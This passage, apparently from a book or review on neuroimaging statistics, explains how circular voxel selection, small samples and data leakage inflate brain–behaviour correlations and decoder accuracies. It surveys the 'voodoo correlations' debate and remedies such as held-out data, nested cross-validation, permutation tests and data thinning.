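The correlations from the other articles clustered around 0.6. Vul and colleagues warn against concluding from this that properly measured relationships are still impressive, if a little weaker. Journals mostly publish significant results, and with so few people, a correlation much below 0.5 would often not have been significant. The independent correlations were therefore also selected for high values, even though nobody had used the trait to choose the voxels.

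The first version of the survey contained mistakes. In January 2009, critics told The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, that it had left out around 50 correlations from the surveyed papers, almost all of which weakened its case. Their published commentary put the number at 54. Vul and colleagues added all but 35 of these before their paper was printed. The 35 came from an exploratory analysis in one paper, and they did not think these were relevant. The count of 66 out of 78 includes those 35, so the pattern does not depend on leaving them out.

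### Strong correlations from random numbers

To show what this way of choosing voxels does, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments. Each had 10 people, with 10,000 voxel values and one behavioral score per person, all unrelated random numbers. They kept the voxels that correlated positively with the behavioral score at p < 0.01, averaged the activity in those voxels, and correlated the average with the score. The resulting correlations were very high, and a scatterplot of one experiment looked convincing.

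When a researcher reports only the voxels that pass a significance threshold, a small sample guarantees that the reported correlations will be high. With 10 people, a one-sided p of 0.01 corresponds to a t statistic of 2.896, and the matching correlation is t/√(t² + n − 2) = 2.896/√(8.39 + 8), or 0.72. About 1% of the 10,000 voxels, or 100, will pass by chance, and each of them must have a correlation of at least 0.72.

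Averaging the selected voxels raises the correlation again, because they all correlate with the behavior and averaging partly cancels the random noise in each. If two voxels each have a correlation of 0.72 with the behavior and their noise is unrelated, their average has a correlation of 0.83. For ten such voxels it is 0.96. The increase is smaller for real voxels because neighbors share much of their noise. Reporting only the best voxel doesn't avoid the problem, since with 10 people about one random voxel in 10,000 will reach a correlation of 0.92.

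Vul and colleagues demonstrated the same error with stock prices. They correlated the daily temperature at a weather station in Adak, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 securities on the New York Stock Exchange over 10 trading days, kept only the securities with the strongest negative correlations, and reported an average correlation of −0.87. This result gives no reason to expect the temperature in Adak to predict those prices the following week.

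### How selection can create a difference between men and women

Several papers that reported very high correlations also reported some near zero, which would be surprising if circular analysis inflated them all. Vul and colleagues found at least part of the explanation in a study of jealousy by Takahashi and colleagues (2006).

Men and women in that study rated how jealous they felt about emotional infidelity. In the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, activity correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In a region of the temporal lobe, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The difference between the sexes was significant at p < 0.001, which suggests that jealousy works differently in men's and women's brains.

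But the researchers had found the insula location by searching for voxels that correlated with jealousy in men, so only the men's figure there was circular. In the temporal lobe, they had searched for voxels that correlated with jealousy in women, so the women's figure was inflated.

The same procedure would give a similar result with random numbers. Among 10,000 random voxels, the best one for ten men will probably have a correlation of about 0.9. In ten women, that voxel's correlation will be zero on average, because nobody chose it to fit the women's scores. Choosing a second voxel by the women's scores will produce the reverse pattern, so the sexes will seem to differ. Men's and women's brains may still respond differently to jealousy, but these correlations are not evidence that they do.

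Circular selection is a particular danger for claims about motives, because the most interesting claims are often about specificity, such as that a region tracks greed but not ambition, or tracks greed in one group but not in another. If a researcher chose the region because it tracks greed in one group in the same data, the other correlations will look weaker even if the region is unrelated to either trait in either group.

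### Whether a whole-brain search is one step or two

In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager rejected the charge that these studies had used an invalid method. Lieberman had co-written the social-rejection study with the 0.88 correlation. The three argued that Vul and colleagues had misunderstood whole-brain regression, in which researchers test the correlation at every voxel, correct for multiple comparisons, and report the regions that pass.

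They argued that this is one valid step, because the correlation and scatterplot that follow only describe a region that has already passed, without a second test on selected data. They objected that the survey's questions were about how researchers had plotted their results, which could not reveal how the researchers had drawn their conclusions. They also pointed out that r and p convey the same information for a given sample size. With 13 people, for example, a correlation of 0.88 always corresponds to the same p-value.

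In *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, the statisticians Lindquist and Gelman found the first part of this defense compelling, though they disclosed that Lindquist worked with Wager. They agreed that most of the studies had probably used a single test and then described the result. They said that if the correction for multiple comparisons was sound, we could still conclude that a region had some correlation with the trait, but the reported correlation would be "radically inflated". Whether the analysis has one step or two affects how far we can trust that a correlation exists, but its reported size is too high either way.

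Lieberman and colleagues replied that the conclusions had never depended on the size of the correlations. Vul and colleagues went back to the papers and found that researchers had repeatedly relied on it. In a 2005 paper, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire correlation and wrote that the brain measure better predicted how accurately people sense their own bodies, "accounting for nearly five times the variance" (74% against 16%). Another team remarked that its correlations were strong compared with those in behavioral research, and one researcher described his results as "insanely strong" in a university press release.

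The 2005 comparison is hard to reconcile with the claim that the correlations were only descriptive, because it uses 74% as an estimate of how much the brain measure explains and sets it beside a figure that had not gone through the same selection.

The size of a correlation also matters scientifically. Vul and colleagues point out that a correlation of 0.1 could arise for many uninteresting reasons. For example, anxious people might drink more coffee or breathe faster, and both change the BOLD signal. Lindquist and Gelman add that almost no two groups of people have exactly the same blood flow, so a large enough study should find significant correlations across most of the brain, and learning that a correlation is not zero would tell us very little.

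One argument was about the title. The paper had circulated online for months as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience" and attracted a lot of attention before it appeared in print with a milder title. Neuroskeptic's blog post *The Voodoo Strikes Back* (2009) counted the change as a victory for the paper's critics. Lieberman and colleagues still resented how the paper had become famous. In their closing complaint, quoted in The Neurocritic's *Voodoo and Type II* (2010), they called it ironic that an attack on a field for winning prominence through shaky statistics had won its own prominence through "problematic claims".

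### How large the inflation is

Lieberman and colleagues accepted that correlations from a whole-brain search are biased upward, but thought the bias was modest. They compared the circular and independent correlations in the survey and estimated the bias at about 0.12.

Vul and colleagues gave two reasons to distrust this estimate. The independent correlations had been filtered by significance, so they were not an unbiased baseline. And a fixed amount of inflation makes no sense, because equal steps in r are not equal steps in strength. Going from 0.58 to 0.70 raises the variance explained from 34% to 49%, while going from 0.10 to 0.22 raises it from 1% to about 5%. The inflation in any one study depends on the number of people, the threshold and the number of voxels, as well as the true correlation and the amount of noise, which are unknown.

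Lieberman and colleagues also suggested that the independent correlations might be too low. A voxel more easily passes a test for responding more to A than to B if the difference is similar in everyone. Choosing voxels this way may therefore favor ones that vary little between people, which leaves less variation for a trait to correlate with. Lieberman and colleagues estimated that correcting for this would raise the independent correlations by about 0.13, enough to close the gap.

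Their explanation predicts that regions chosen by anatomy, which have no such restriction, should have higher correlations than those chosen by a contrast. Vul and colleagues compared the two in their sample and found no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.06, well short of 0.13.

The two sides also disagreed about how easily noise alone could produce such correlations. Lieberman and colleagues concluded from their own simulation that studies of typical size would rarely find large correlations without a true effect. They noted that the surveyed studies had 18 people on average, not 10. Vul and colleagues replied that this average was misleading, because the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 had 12 people on average and never more than 16. But they also said that their noise simulation might have given readers the wrong impression,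 and that they did not think most of the published correlations were pure noise.

A direct way to measure the bias is to reanalyze a study. When Vul and colleagues wrote their reply, they knew of one such attempt, by Poldrack and Mumford. Poldrack and Mumford cross-validated a circular correlation of about 0.81 by choosing the voxels in some scanning runs and measuring the correlation in others, and it fell to about 0.56.

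Poldrack and Mumford considered the bias relatively small and thought the original paper's claims held up, but warned that this might not be true of other papers. Vul and colleagues cited the same result as an overestimate by a factor of at least two, which is about right for the variance explained (66% versus 31%). The relationship did survive, but even the lower correlation of 0.56 may be too high, because both sets of runs came from the same people.

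Lindquist and Gelman proposed reducing the inflation without splitting the data. Their multilevel model estimates all the voxels' correlations together and pulls each one toward the average, moving the noisiest furthest. Suppose true correlations across the brain average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and with 13 people the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.28. The noise variance is then four times the variance of the true correlations, so each estimate should move four-fifths of the way to the average. A voxel measured at 0.8 would become 0.24. This example simplifies their model, which also assumes that most correlations are near zero. They admitted that the model would be difficult to fit to real data because neighboring voxels are not independent.

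### Small samples as the main cause

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but argued that circular analysis could not be the main cause, because the same inflation appears in studies that avoid it.

In one example, researchers choose ten regions by anatomy, before looking at any activity, and test each one for a correlation with behavior. The true correlation is 0.4 in every region, and the study has 20 people. With a threshold corrected for ten tests, about one region will be significant, and its correlation will average 0.69. The researchers haven't double dipped, but anyone who reads only about the significant regions will think the relationship is much stronger than it is. With so few people and so strict a threshold, only overestimates of the true correlation can be significant. The study would also miss most of the real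 effects, so a weak relationship spread over half the brain would look like a strong one in one or two spots.

A reader can also check whether larger studies find correlations as high. If the true correlations were around 0.8, large studies should find them more reliably than small ones. Yarkoni knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation that high. He also described two studies by the same group that correlated a personality trait related to extraversion with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex during a memory task. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.84 in the study of 14 people, but the correlation was −0.28 in the study of 53.

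Vul and colleagues tested his observation on their own sample and confirmed it. Smaller studies explained more variance whether or not they had used circular analysis, with correlations between sample size (on a logarithmic scale) and variance explained of −0.62 and −0.58. But Vul and colleagues still thought circular analysis mattered. They compared it to the file-drawer problem, in which researchers publish only their significant results. A scientist who tests ten regions can hide at most nine results, while a circular search of the brain hides tens of thousands, so the correlation it selects is likely to be more extreme.

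The disagreement is partly about where to draw the line, since both sides describe researchers reporting estimates because they are large. But the remedies differ in practice. Recruiting more people reduces the inflation even in a circular analysis, because with 1,000 people a correlation of only about 0.1 is enough to pass a threshold of p < 0.001. Using separate data removes the bias from choosing voxels, but a small study will still exaggerate the effect if researchers report only significant results. A reader therefore has to check both sample size and independence, and a study of 15 people that used an independent region has dealt only with the bias from choosing voxels.

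### When the correction itself is wrong

The defense by Lieberman and colleagues depends on researchers correcting properly for multiple comparisons. Vul and colleagues found some papers in which this had not been done. These papers required a cluster of 10 neighboring voxels, each with p < 0.005, and cited a 1995 paper by Forman and colleagues as showing that this was strict enough. One of them, the social-rejection study, stated that the chance of a false positive at each voxel was below one in a million.

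When Vul and colleagues simulated noise using that study's scan settings, a false cluster appeared in nearly every run. The chance of a false positive was about 0.002 per voxel, which gives about 156 false voxels in a volume of 77,824, whereas the published figure would imply fewer than 0.1. To keep the chance of any false cluster below 5%, the study would have needed clusters of at least 41 voxels. Part of the scanned volume is not brain, so Vul and colleagues repeated the calculation for a tenth of the volume. Noise still produced a false cluster 60% of the time, and the required cluster size was 27 voxels.

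They suspected that the researchers in the rejection study had taken their false-positive rate from the wrong table. Forman and colleagues had calculated that rate for a single flat slice with very little blurring, but the researchers searched a three-dimensional volume and blurred their images over more than twice the width of a voxel. Clusters can grow in more directions in three dimensions, and blurring makes the signals in neighboring voxels rise and fall together, so large clusters appear by chance much more often.

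Vul and colleagues stressed that most of the papers they surveyed did not make this mistake. When a paper did, a reader cannot assume that the correlation is inflated but real. Its size comes from a circular analysis, and the search meant to show that it exists had a much higher error rate than the researchers believed.

### The same problem outside brain imaging

Critics complained that Vul and colleagues had singled out social neuroscience. Vul and colleagues agreed in their reply that the problem was much older and broader, citing a 1950 example from psychological testing. Test designers often chose the questions that best predicted an outcome, such as graduating from college, then used the same students to show how well the test worked. Cureton dismissed any validity score produced this way as "Baloney!" after he tried the method with random outcomes and got an impressive score.

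Fiedler (2011), in *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere*, argued that choosing voxels is only one of many choices that inflate results. Psychologists also choose the pictures, words, tasks, questionnaires and time intervals that bring out an effect most clearly. For example, Tversky and Kahneman found that people think more English words start with K than have K as the third letter, though the opposite is true. When other researchers tested more letters, most of the letters did not show the effect.

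One of Fiedler's examples, which applies directly to studies of traits, is that researchers can strengthen a result by comparing people at the extremes. In the five-person example of anxiety and brain activity, dropping the person in the middle raises the correlation from 0.80 to 0.86, although the other four people's scores stay the same.

Fiedler also objected to the usual remedy, which is to choose voxels using half of a sample and test them on the other half. He saw little difference between this and piloting several sets of pictures, keeping the set that works, and then reporting one successful main study, since in both cases the researcher has picked the conditions that favor the hypothesis.

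He is right about what the result represents, but he goes too far in using that to argue against separate data. If researchers choose voxels in one group of people and measure them in another, the second group gives an unbiased estimate of the correlation in those voxels, which will often be lower than in the first group. Voxels that reached 0.9 in the first group purely by chance would average zero in the second. The estimate can't show whether the relationship would hold with a different task, questionnaire or set of pictures.

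### What each side accepted

Critics and defenders quickly agreed on the main point, that a correlation is too high on average if researchers chose the voxels because they showed that correlation. Vul and colleagues had invited corrections, but nobody showed that they had misclassified a study's method.

*Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* then set out what five researchers from different sides of the debate could agree on. The five were Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Vul, Poldrack, and Nichols, who had written a commentary defending existing practice. Each answered 14 questions separately before they drafted joint answers. They agreed that a circular estimate is not a useful measure of effect size and should not be the basis for an inference. They also agreed that a claim about people in general needs to be tested in a separate group of people, which is stricter than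 splitting the data by scanning run, as Vul and colleagues had first recommended.

The group disagreed about whether to publish circular estimates. Kriegeskorte and Vul said no, and Vul argued that such estimates can only mislead. Nichols would allow them if the researchers label them clearly and have detected the effect by a valid method, because a plot can expose outliers. Poldrack wanted a non-circular estimate reported beside them.

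They also differed on how much harm circular analysis had done. Vul guessed that a third to a half of published fMRI papers contained at least a slight distortion, but thought extreme cases were uncommon. Nichols thought it caused very few false positives and that failing to correct for multiple comparisons was the greater danger. He added that budgets rarely cover two experiments, so researchers may have to choose between finding where an effect is and measuring how large it is.

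Lieberman and colleagues said that other studies had replicated some of the original findings. Vul and colleagues answered that this depends on what counts as a replication. Finding a correlation in roughly the same place supports the claim that some relationship exists, provided that researchers say in advance how close the location must be. Confirming a correlation of 0.88 requires measuring the same region in new people, without using their scores to locate it. When they replied, Vul and colleagues knew of no study that had done this for any of the circular correlations they had criticized.

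## Testing the signal on data that did not help to choose it

A fair test of a brain signal uses data that had no influence on the voxels, settings or weights the researchers chose. Researchers can arrange this in several ways, which differ mainly in the resources they require.

### Choosing the region without the test data

The easiest way is to choose the region in advance from a published anatomical brain atlas. The researchers average the signal over all the region's voxels in each person and compute one correlation with the trait. Because they run only one test, they don't need to correct for multiple comparisons.

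Real responses rarely fill the area an atlas outlines. If 50 of a region's 500 voxels track a trait, the average also includes 450 that don't. The average gives a fair estimate for the whole region, but it may be far weaker than the relationship in those 50 voxels. An atlas also leaves some choices open. A researcher who tries the left amygdala, the right amygdala and both together, then reports the strongest result, has still used the data to choose the region.

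Researchers can also choose voxels with a separate task, known as a localizer. For a study of selfishness, they might find the voxels that respond when people win money in a guessing game, then measure those voxels while the same people win money for themselves or for a charity. This fits each person's brain better than an atlas does, but it takes extra scanning time. Researchers must also assume that the voxels that respond to winning a guess are the ones that matter for selfishness. If other voxels matter more, the researchers will miss them.

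### Splitting the people in half

For a claim about differences between people, researchers who don't know which brain region to test can assign the participants at random to two groups and search the whole brain in one group. They write down the region they find, then compute the correlation in that region once, in the other group.

Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. If the true correlation in a region is 0.3, 95% of studies with 40 people will observe a value between about −0.01 and 0.56. If 20 of the 40 are used for the search, the range for the remaining 20 is about −0.16 to 0.66. With only 20 people, the search will also miss more real regions and find more that correlate only by chance. The region also depends on which people are in which half, so two researchers with the same data can end up studying different parts of the brain. They can swap the halves and average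 the two results, which recovers some precision but leaves them with two regions to explain.

### Repeating every choice inside each fold

Cross-validation wastes less data, but it only works if the researchers repeat every step that uses the labels in each round, or fold, without that fold's test data. The labels are the conditions or trait scores that the decoder is meant to predict.

The standard demonstration comes from *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. They generated 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 random predictors unrelated to the classes, so no classifier could be expected to have an error rate below 50%. They then used all 50 samples to pick the 100 predictors most correlated with the class, and cross-validated a classifier on those 100. The classifier gave each held-out sample the class of the most similar training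 sample. Over 50 simulations, its average cross-validation error was 3%.

The reason is the same as in the random-number decoding by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random predictor and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The best 100 of 5,000 predictors are the top 2%, so each has a correlation of at least 0.33, positive or negative. One such predictor would sort about two-thirds of the samples correctly, and 100 of them together sort nearly all. Because the researchers used the held-out samples to pick these predictors, the correlations appear in those samples too. When the researchers pick the 100 predictors again in every fold, using only the training samples, the error returns to about 50%.

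Testing more people reduces the bias from selecting measurements before cross-validation but doesn't remove it. Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation* gives an example with 200 people and 1,000 gene measurements, in which the researcher picks the 20 most significant genes before cross-validating. A rough calculation suggests that accuracy would still be near 80% if all the measurements were noise.

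Decoders also have settings, such as how many voxels to keep, and choosing the setting with the best test score is another selection. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the setting with a second round of cross-validation inside the training data. With eight scanning runs, the researchers set run 8 aside and compare settings on runs 1 to 7, training on six and testing on the remaining one in rotation. They retrain the decoder on all seven runs with the best setting and score it on run 8. They repeat the process until each run has been set aside once. In the intention study by Haynes and colleagues, the same approach could have chosen the best location in the prefrontal cortex from the training runs alone, and the score there would not have been the highest of many test scores.

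In a large comparison of decoding methods, *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) confirmed that nested cross-validation can tune a decoder without circularity, but found that sensible default settings can work better. It also advised against the popular practice of leaving out one observation at a time, which gave unstable and biased estimates, while repeated random splits did better.

A less obvious drawback of cross-validation is that each fold selects somewhat different voxels. The final score therefore applies to the whole procedure, and there may be no single region that the researchers can say encodes the trait.

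### Using an outside dataset

The most demanding test is to freeze the finished decoder, including its voxels, weights and cut-off, and apply it once to data from a different study. Researchers can also use a lockbox, a portion of the original data that they set aside at the start and open only for the final evaluation. Either test works only once, because researchers who adjust the decoder after a disappointing score and try again on the same data are using those data for training.

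Outside data differ in scanner, population, procedure and noise, so a drop in accuracy has more than one possible explanation. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition to detect autism from brain scans, in which the organizers kept the test data private. The best entries reached an area under the curve of about 0.80. (This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the diagnosis than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) The figure fell to 0.72 on data from a scanning site that the organizers added after the competition closed. Since the private data had already ruled out most overfitting, much of that drop may reflect real differences between sites.

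### How test data leak into a decoder

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the decoder or the choices behind it. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced five forms of leakage to measure the effect of each. They used scans of people at rest from four large datasets. For each person, they calculated how closely activity in every pair of 268 brain regions rose and fell together, which gives 35,778 connections. They then used the 5% most relevant connections to predict a score for attention problems, performance on a reasoning test, and age.

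This table gives results from one dataset of 424 to 605 young people. The first row is the correlation between predicted and actual scores in a correct analysis, and the other rows give the change each error produced.

| Analysis | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Choosing connections on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Including 20% of the people twice | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
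| Putting relatives in both training and test sets | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correcting for scanner site on all the data | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Removing the influence of other variables on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Choosing the connections before splitting the data inflated the weakest signals the most. It produced a correlation of 0.48 for attention problems, although the scans contained no usable information about them. It hardly changed the result for age, which the scans predict well. This is a problem for claims about traits and motives, because their true relationships with brain activity are usually weak, and the inflation from a leak can easily be larger than the true effect.

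Choosing the connections on all the data also changed which connections seemed to matter. The weights in these models correlated at only 0.39 to 0.72 with those in the correct models, so an account based on them of which brain networks underlie the trait would be unreliable.

Relatives made little difference partly because most participants had none in the dataset. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used only twins, the inflation rose to between 0.02 and 0.04. Sample size mattered more. They repeatedly drew small samples from the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 children, and predicted reasoning scores. In a single round of cross-validation, splitting up families changed the correlation by −0.34 to +0.25 with 100 children and by −0.12 to +0.13 with 400. Much of that spread is ordinary instability, since it shrank when they took the median of several rounds.

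A prominent 2017 article claimed to predict suicidal thoughts in young people. When other researchers corrected its feature selection so that it no longer used the test data, the model had no predictive power. The journal has since retracted the article, which had 254 citations.

Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, examined studies that detect schizophrenia with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. Researchers often cut each recording into pieces a few seconds long and assign the pieces at random to the training and test sets. The model can then learn to recognize individuals and label a test piece correctly because it saw that person's diagnosis in training. Of 119 published evaluations, 74 had leakage, either from this kind of split or from selecting features before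 the split, and 20 gave too little detail to tell. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without it.

Those studies differ in other ways, so Racz and Csukly also ran both versions on the same data. In a dataset of 14 patients and 14 healthy people, one model scored 97.5% when pieces of the same person's data could be in both the training and test sets, and 64.7% when each person's data stayed in one set. Selecting features too early inflated accuracy less, by about 9 points on average in one type of model and hardly at all in another. That may be because they had only about 400 features to choose from, whereas Rosenblatt's team had tens of thousands of connections.

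If researchers treat slices of one brain scan as separate examples, slices from the same person can end up in both the training and test data. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review, cites an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy was 94% when they split the data by slice and 66% when they split it by person.

Leakage can also distort meta-analyses. One found that brain scans predict who will respond to treatment for depression better than clinical information does. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, found signs of leakage in at least 20 of its scanning studies, or 45%. The meta-analysis measured performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive prediction in people who respond divided by the odds in people who don't. Leaving out the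 suspect studies lowered this ratio from about 12.6 to 7.5 for brain scans and from about 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical information. Brain scans still did better, but the margin was smaller and only just significant (p = 0.04).

Ubaida and colleagues re-examined an autism detector with a reported balanced accuracy of 0.999. In two of its datasets, both questionnaires, the diagnosis label was the sum of the ten answers, cut off at a fixed score, so the model was predicting the label from the same answers that defined it. Removing those datasets lowered the accuracy by 0.362. After the remaining errors were fixed, the best-performing valid model reached 0.632. They also found that one network classified whether someone had been in its training data more accurately (0.710) than whether that person had autism (0.610), which shows how easily a decoder learns to recognize individual people.

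Their results on correcting for scanner site differ slightly from those of Rosenblatt's team. Letting the test site's scans influence the correction significantly improved two of their five imaging models, by 0.02 to 0.03. They held out whole sites, which tests how well a decoder would work on a new scanner, while Rosenblatt's team allowed data from the same site in both the training and test sets. Whether a step counts as leakage can therefore depend on what the researchers claim their decoder can do.

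### How little a small test set can show

Even a test on independent data is imprecise when it includes few cases. If a decoder has a true accuracy p and is tested on n independent cases, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a decoder that performs at chance, p is 0.5. With 100 cases, the standard error is 0.05, and 95% of measured accuracies will fall within about 10 points of 50%. With 30 cases, the range is about 18 points either way, so such a decoder can score 65% by chance.

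For a claim about differences between people, 30 people with 10 scans each still provide only 30 independent cases.

Suppose a study correctly identifies selfish people from brain scans in 21 of 30 cases, or 70% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 83%). Guessing would do this well about 2% of the time, so the result is statistically significant. But if the researchers had tried 20 unrelated regions and reported the best one, the chance of at least one reaching 21 by luck would be about 35%.

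Those calculations are optimistic for cross-validation. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) puts the error for typical neuroimaging samples of 100 at around 10 points either way. In a blog post about the paper, Varoquaux describes the simple formula as the best case. It gives about 7 points for 100 samples if the decoder is fairly accurate, and published neuroimaging studies show larger errors. He also warns that the error bars in many papers, calculated from the spread of scores across folds, are much too small. One reason is that the decoders in different folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent.

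### Testing against shuffled labels

A permutation test estimates how well a decoder would score by luck, without relying on a formula. The researchers shuffle the labels at random to break any real link with brain activity, then rerun the analysis. They do this 1,000 times and count how many shuffled runs did at least as well as the real one. If 40 did, p is (40 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 0.041. The extra 1 counts the real labeling as one of the possible ones. The earlier example with five people and 120 possible orders of anxiety scores was a permutation test that covered every order.

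This is worth doing because chance performance varies widely in small samples. Discover's *Machine Learning* reports a simulation in which Combrisson and Jerbi ran three kinds of classifier on pure noise. With small samples, all three regularly exceeded 50% accuracy under every form of cross-validation tested.

In a permutation test, the researchers have to shuffle the labels that could have been different by chance. In a decoding study, that usually means choosing at random, for each scanning run, whether to swap the labels of the two conditions. With eight runs there are only 256 ways to do this, and swapping the labels in every run gives the same accuracy as swapping none, so the lowest possible p-value for one person is 2/256, or 0.008.

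Permutation tests also need to rerun every step, including the selection of voxels. In the example by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, a researcher who keeps the 100 chosen predictors fixed while shuffling the class labels will see accuracies near 50%, and the original score of 97% will look overwhelming. If the researcher picks 100 new predictors after each shuffle, the shuffled runs will also score about 97%, and p will be about 0.5. This full permutation test correctly finds no evidence of a signal, but the accuracy of 97% is still wrong. A valid p-value from a permutation test therefore doesn't show that the reported effect size is valid.

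### Correcting for the selection instead of avoiding it

Splitting discards whatever the search half could have contributed to the measurement. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews statistical methods that lose less information. It starts with a version of the lucky-voxel problem, in which someone measures many candidates, picks the highest, and calculates an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it. In simulations where no candidate had a real effect, these intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. They contained it 78% of the time with a medium effect and 89% with a strong one, because a strong effect is usually picked for its real size rather than by luck.

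Widening the intervals to allow for multiple comparisons can still leave them unreliable for the selected candidate. In a simulation with one real effect among many zeros, Bonferroni intervals contained the true value every time the real effect was selected, but only 81% of the time when a candidate with no effect was selected. The average over both cases was above 90%, which hides this failure. Neufeld and colleagues argue that researchers should want an interval that is reliable for the candidate they chose. They acknowledge that others accept the average, partly because the stricter goal can leave almost no power to detect anything.

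One way to reach the stricter goal is to calculate the p-value given that the candidate was selected. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best voxel measures 2.5 and the runner-up measures 2.4. An ordinary test gives the best voxel a one-sided p-value of 0.006. But it had to exceed 2.4 to be selected, and a voxel with no real effect that exceeds 2.4 will also exceed 2.5 about 76% of the time. The correct p-value is therefore 0.76. If the runner-up had measured only 0.5, the correct p-value would be 0.02, which would be good evidence of an effect.

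This method uses all the data both to choose the signal and to test it. If the signal barely passed selection, though, so little information is left for the test that the confidence interval can become extremely wide. The method also needs a separate mathematical derivation for each selection rule, and it can't correct for a researcher who looked through the maps informally and picked something interesting.

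Data thinning avoids both problems by splitting each measurement instead of splitting the people. Suppose a voxel's measured effect Y has a true value μ and normally distributed noise with a known variance σ². The researcher picks a fraction ε for the selection, generates a random number ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and calculates:

Y(select) = εY + ζ

Y(measure) = (1 − ε)Y − ζ

The two parts add up to Y, and they are independent. With σ² = 4 and ε = 0.5, each part contains half of Y, so the original noise gives them a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. The random number has a variance of 1 and is added to one part and subtracted from the other, which contributes −1 and brings the covariance to zero. The researcher can then search thousands of voxels in any way using the first part, and measure the effect in the chosen voxel using the second part, divided by 1 − ε to restore its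 scale.

Thinning helps where splitting can't, such as when there is only one measurement of each candidate. It also lets every participant contribute to both halves of the analysis. When some participants provide more information about an effect than others, thinning puts an exact share of that information in each half, whereas a random split may leave almost none in the half used to measure the effect.

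Thinning depends on knowing the noise variance. If the noise in the example above had a variance of 9, the shared variance would be 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, and the measurement would again be biased toward the selection. Neufeld and colleagues tried thinning on gene activity in cells of a single type, where no real differences should exist. It produced fewer false positives than double dipping but still somewhat too many, probably because the data did not follow the assumed distribution. Because thinning adds random numbers, two researchers with the same data can also select different candidates.

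Perry, Panigrahi and Witten (2026), in *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning*, relax some of these requirements for regression methods that use the data to select predictors. They add the noise to a summary of the whole dataset. If the observations are independent and the sample is large, this summary is close to normal even when the individual measurements are not, and researchers can use ordinary software for both steps.

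Neither paper applies thinning to brain scans. In principle, thinning suits a search for voxels that correlate with a trait, but noise is correlated between neighboring voxels, and the random numbers used for thinning would need the same correlations. These are hard to estimate with tens of thousands of voxels and a few dozen people. For now, readers can more easily trust a result tested on held-out data from the same study or on an outside sample.

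### Cross-validating a brain–behavior effect

Researchers routinely cross-validate decoders, but they seldom cross-validate the simpler analyses that relate a trait to one voxel at a time. Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, propose making cross-validation standard for these analyses. Using brain scans of 3,401 people, some with depression, they related gray matter density to body mass index, which they chose because its link with brain structure is fairly strong and replicates well.

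In the full sample, body mass index explained at most 3.6% of the variance in any voxel. They took that voxel and four others, including one with essentially no effect, and drew 500 random samples at each of 18 sizes. With 25 people, the ordinary analysis put the strongest effect at 9.1% on average, and the voxel with no effect at 5.6%. Individual samples went as high as 53.5%. (The main text gives this maximum as 0.734, which appears to be the correlation before squaring.)

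They then divided each sample into five parts. They used four parts to estimate how gray matter changes with body mass index, and the fifth to check whether that estimate improved the prediction. In small samples it mostly made the prediction worse, which gives a negative explained variance. The estimate began to improve the prediction in new people at about 100 participants for the strongest voxel and about 400 for a voxel with a true explained variance of 0.5%, but it never did so for the voxel with no effect.

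The procedure is good at detecting a problem but poor at correcting it. With 25 people, a voxel with a real effect of 3.6% and a voxel with no effect both fail, so a failure shows only that the sample is too small to tell them apart. Goltermann and colleagues make the same point and add that an inflated effect occasionally passes by luck.

Part of the reported inflation also comes from how explained variance is calculated. It can't be negative in an ordinary analysis, so noise in either direction raises it. With 25 people and eight other quantities in the model, noise alone should explain about 1/17, or 5.9%, close to the reported 5.6%. A signed correlation would not have this bias on average.

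The test is also easier than the one most researchers face, because the team picked its five voxels from the full sample. A researcher with only 25 participants would have to find the best voxel using those 25. Cross-validating every voxel and reporting the one with the best score would reintroduce the selection bias, so the search has to be repeated within each fold, using only the training data.

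### One dataset and 70 analyses

Independent data protect against noise in the selection of voxels, but the result can still be biased if a researcher tries several analyses and keeps the one that works. Researchers choose how much to blur the images, how to deal with head movement, which software to use and how to correct for multiple comparisons, and these choices can change the result.

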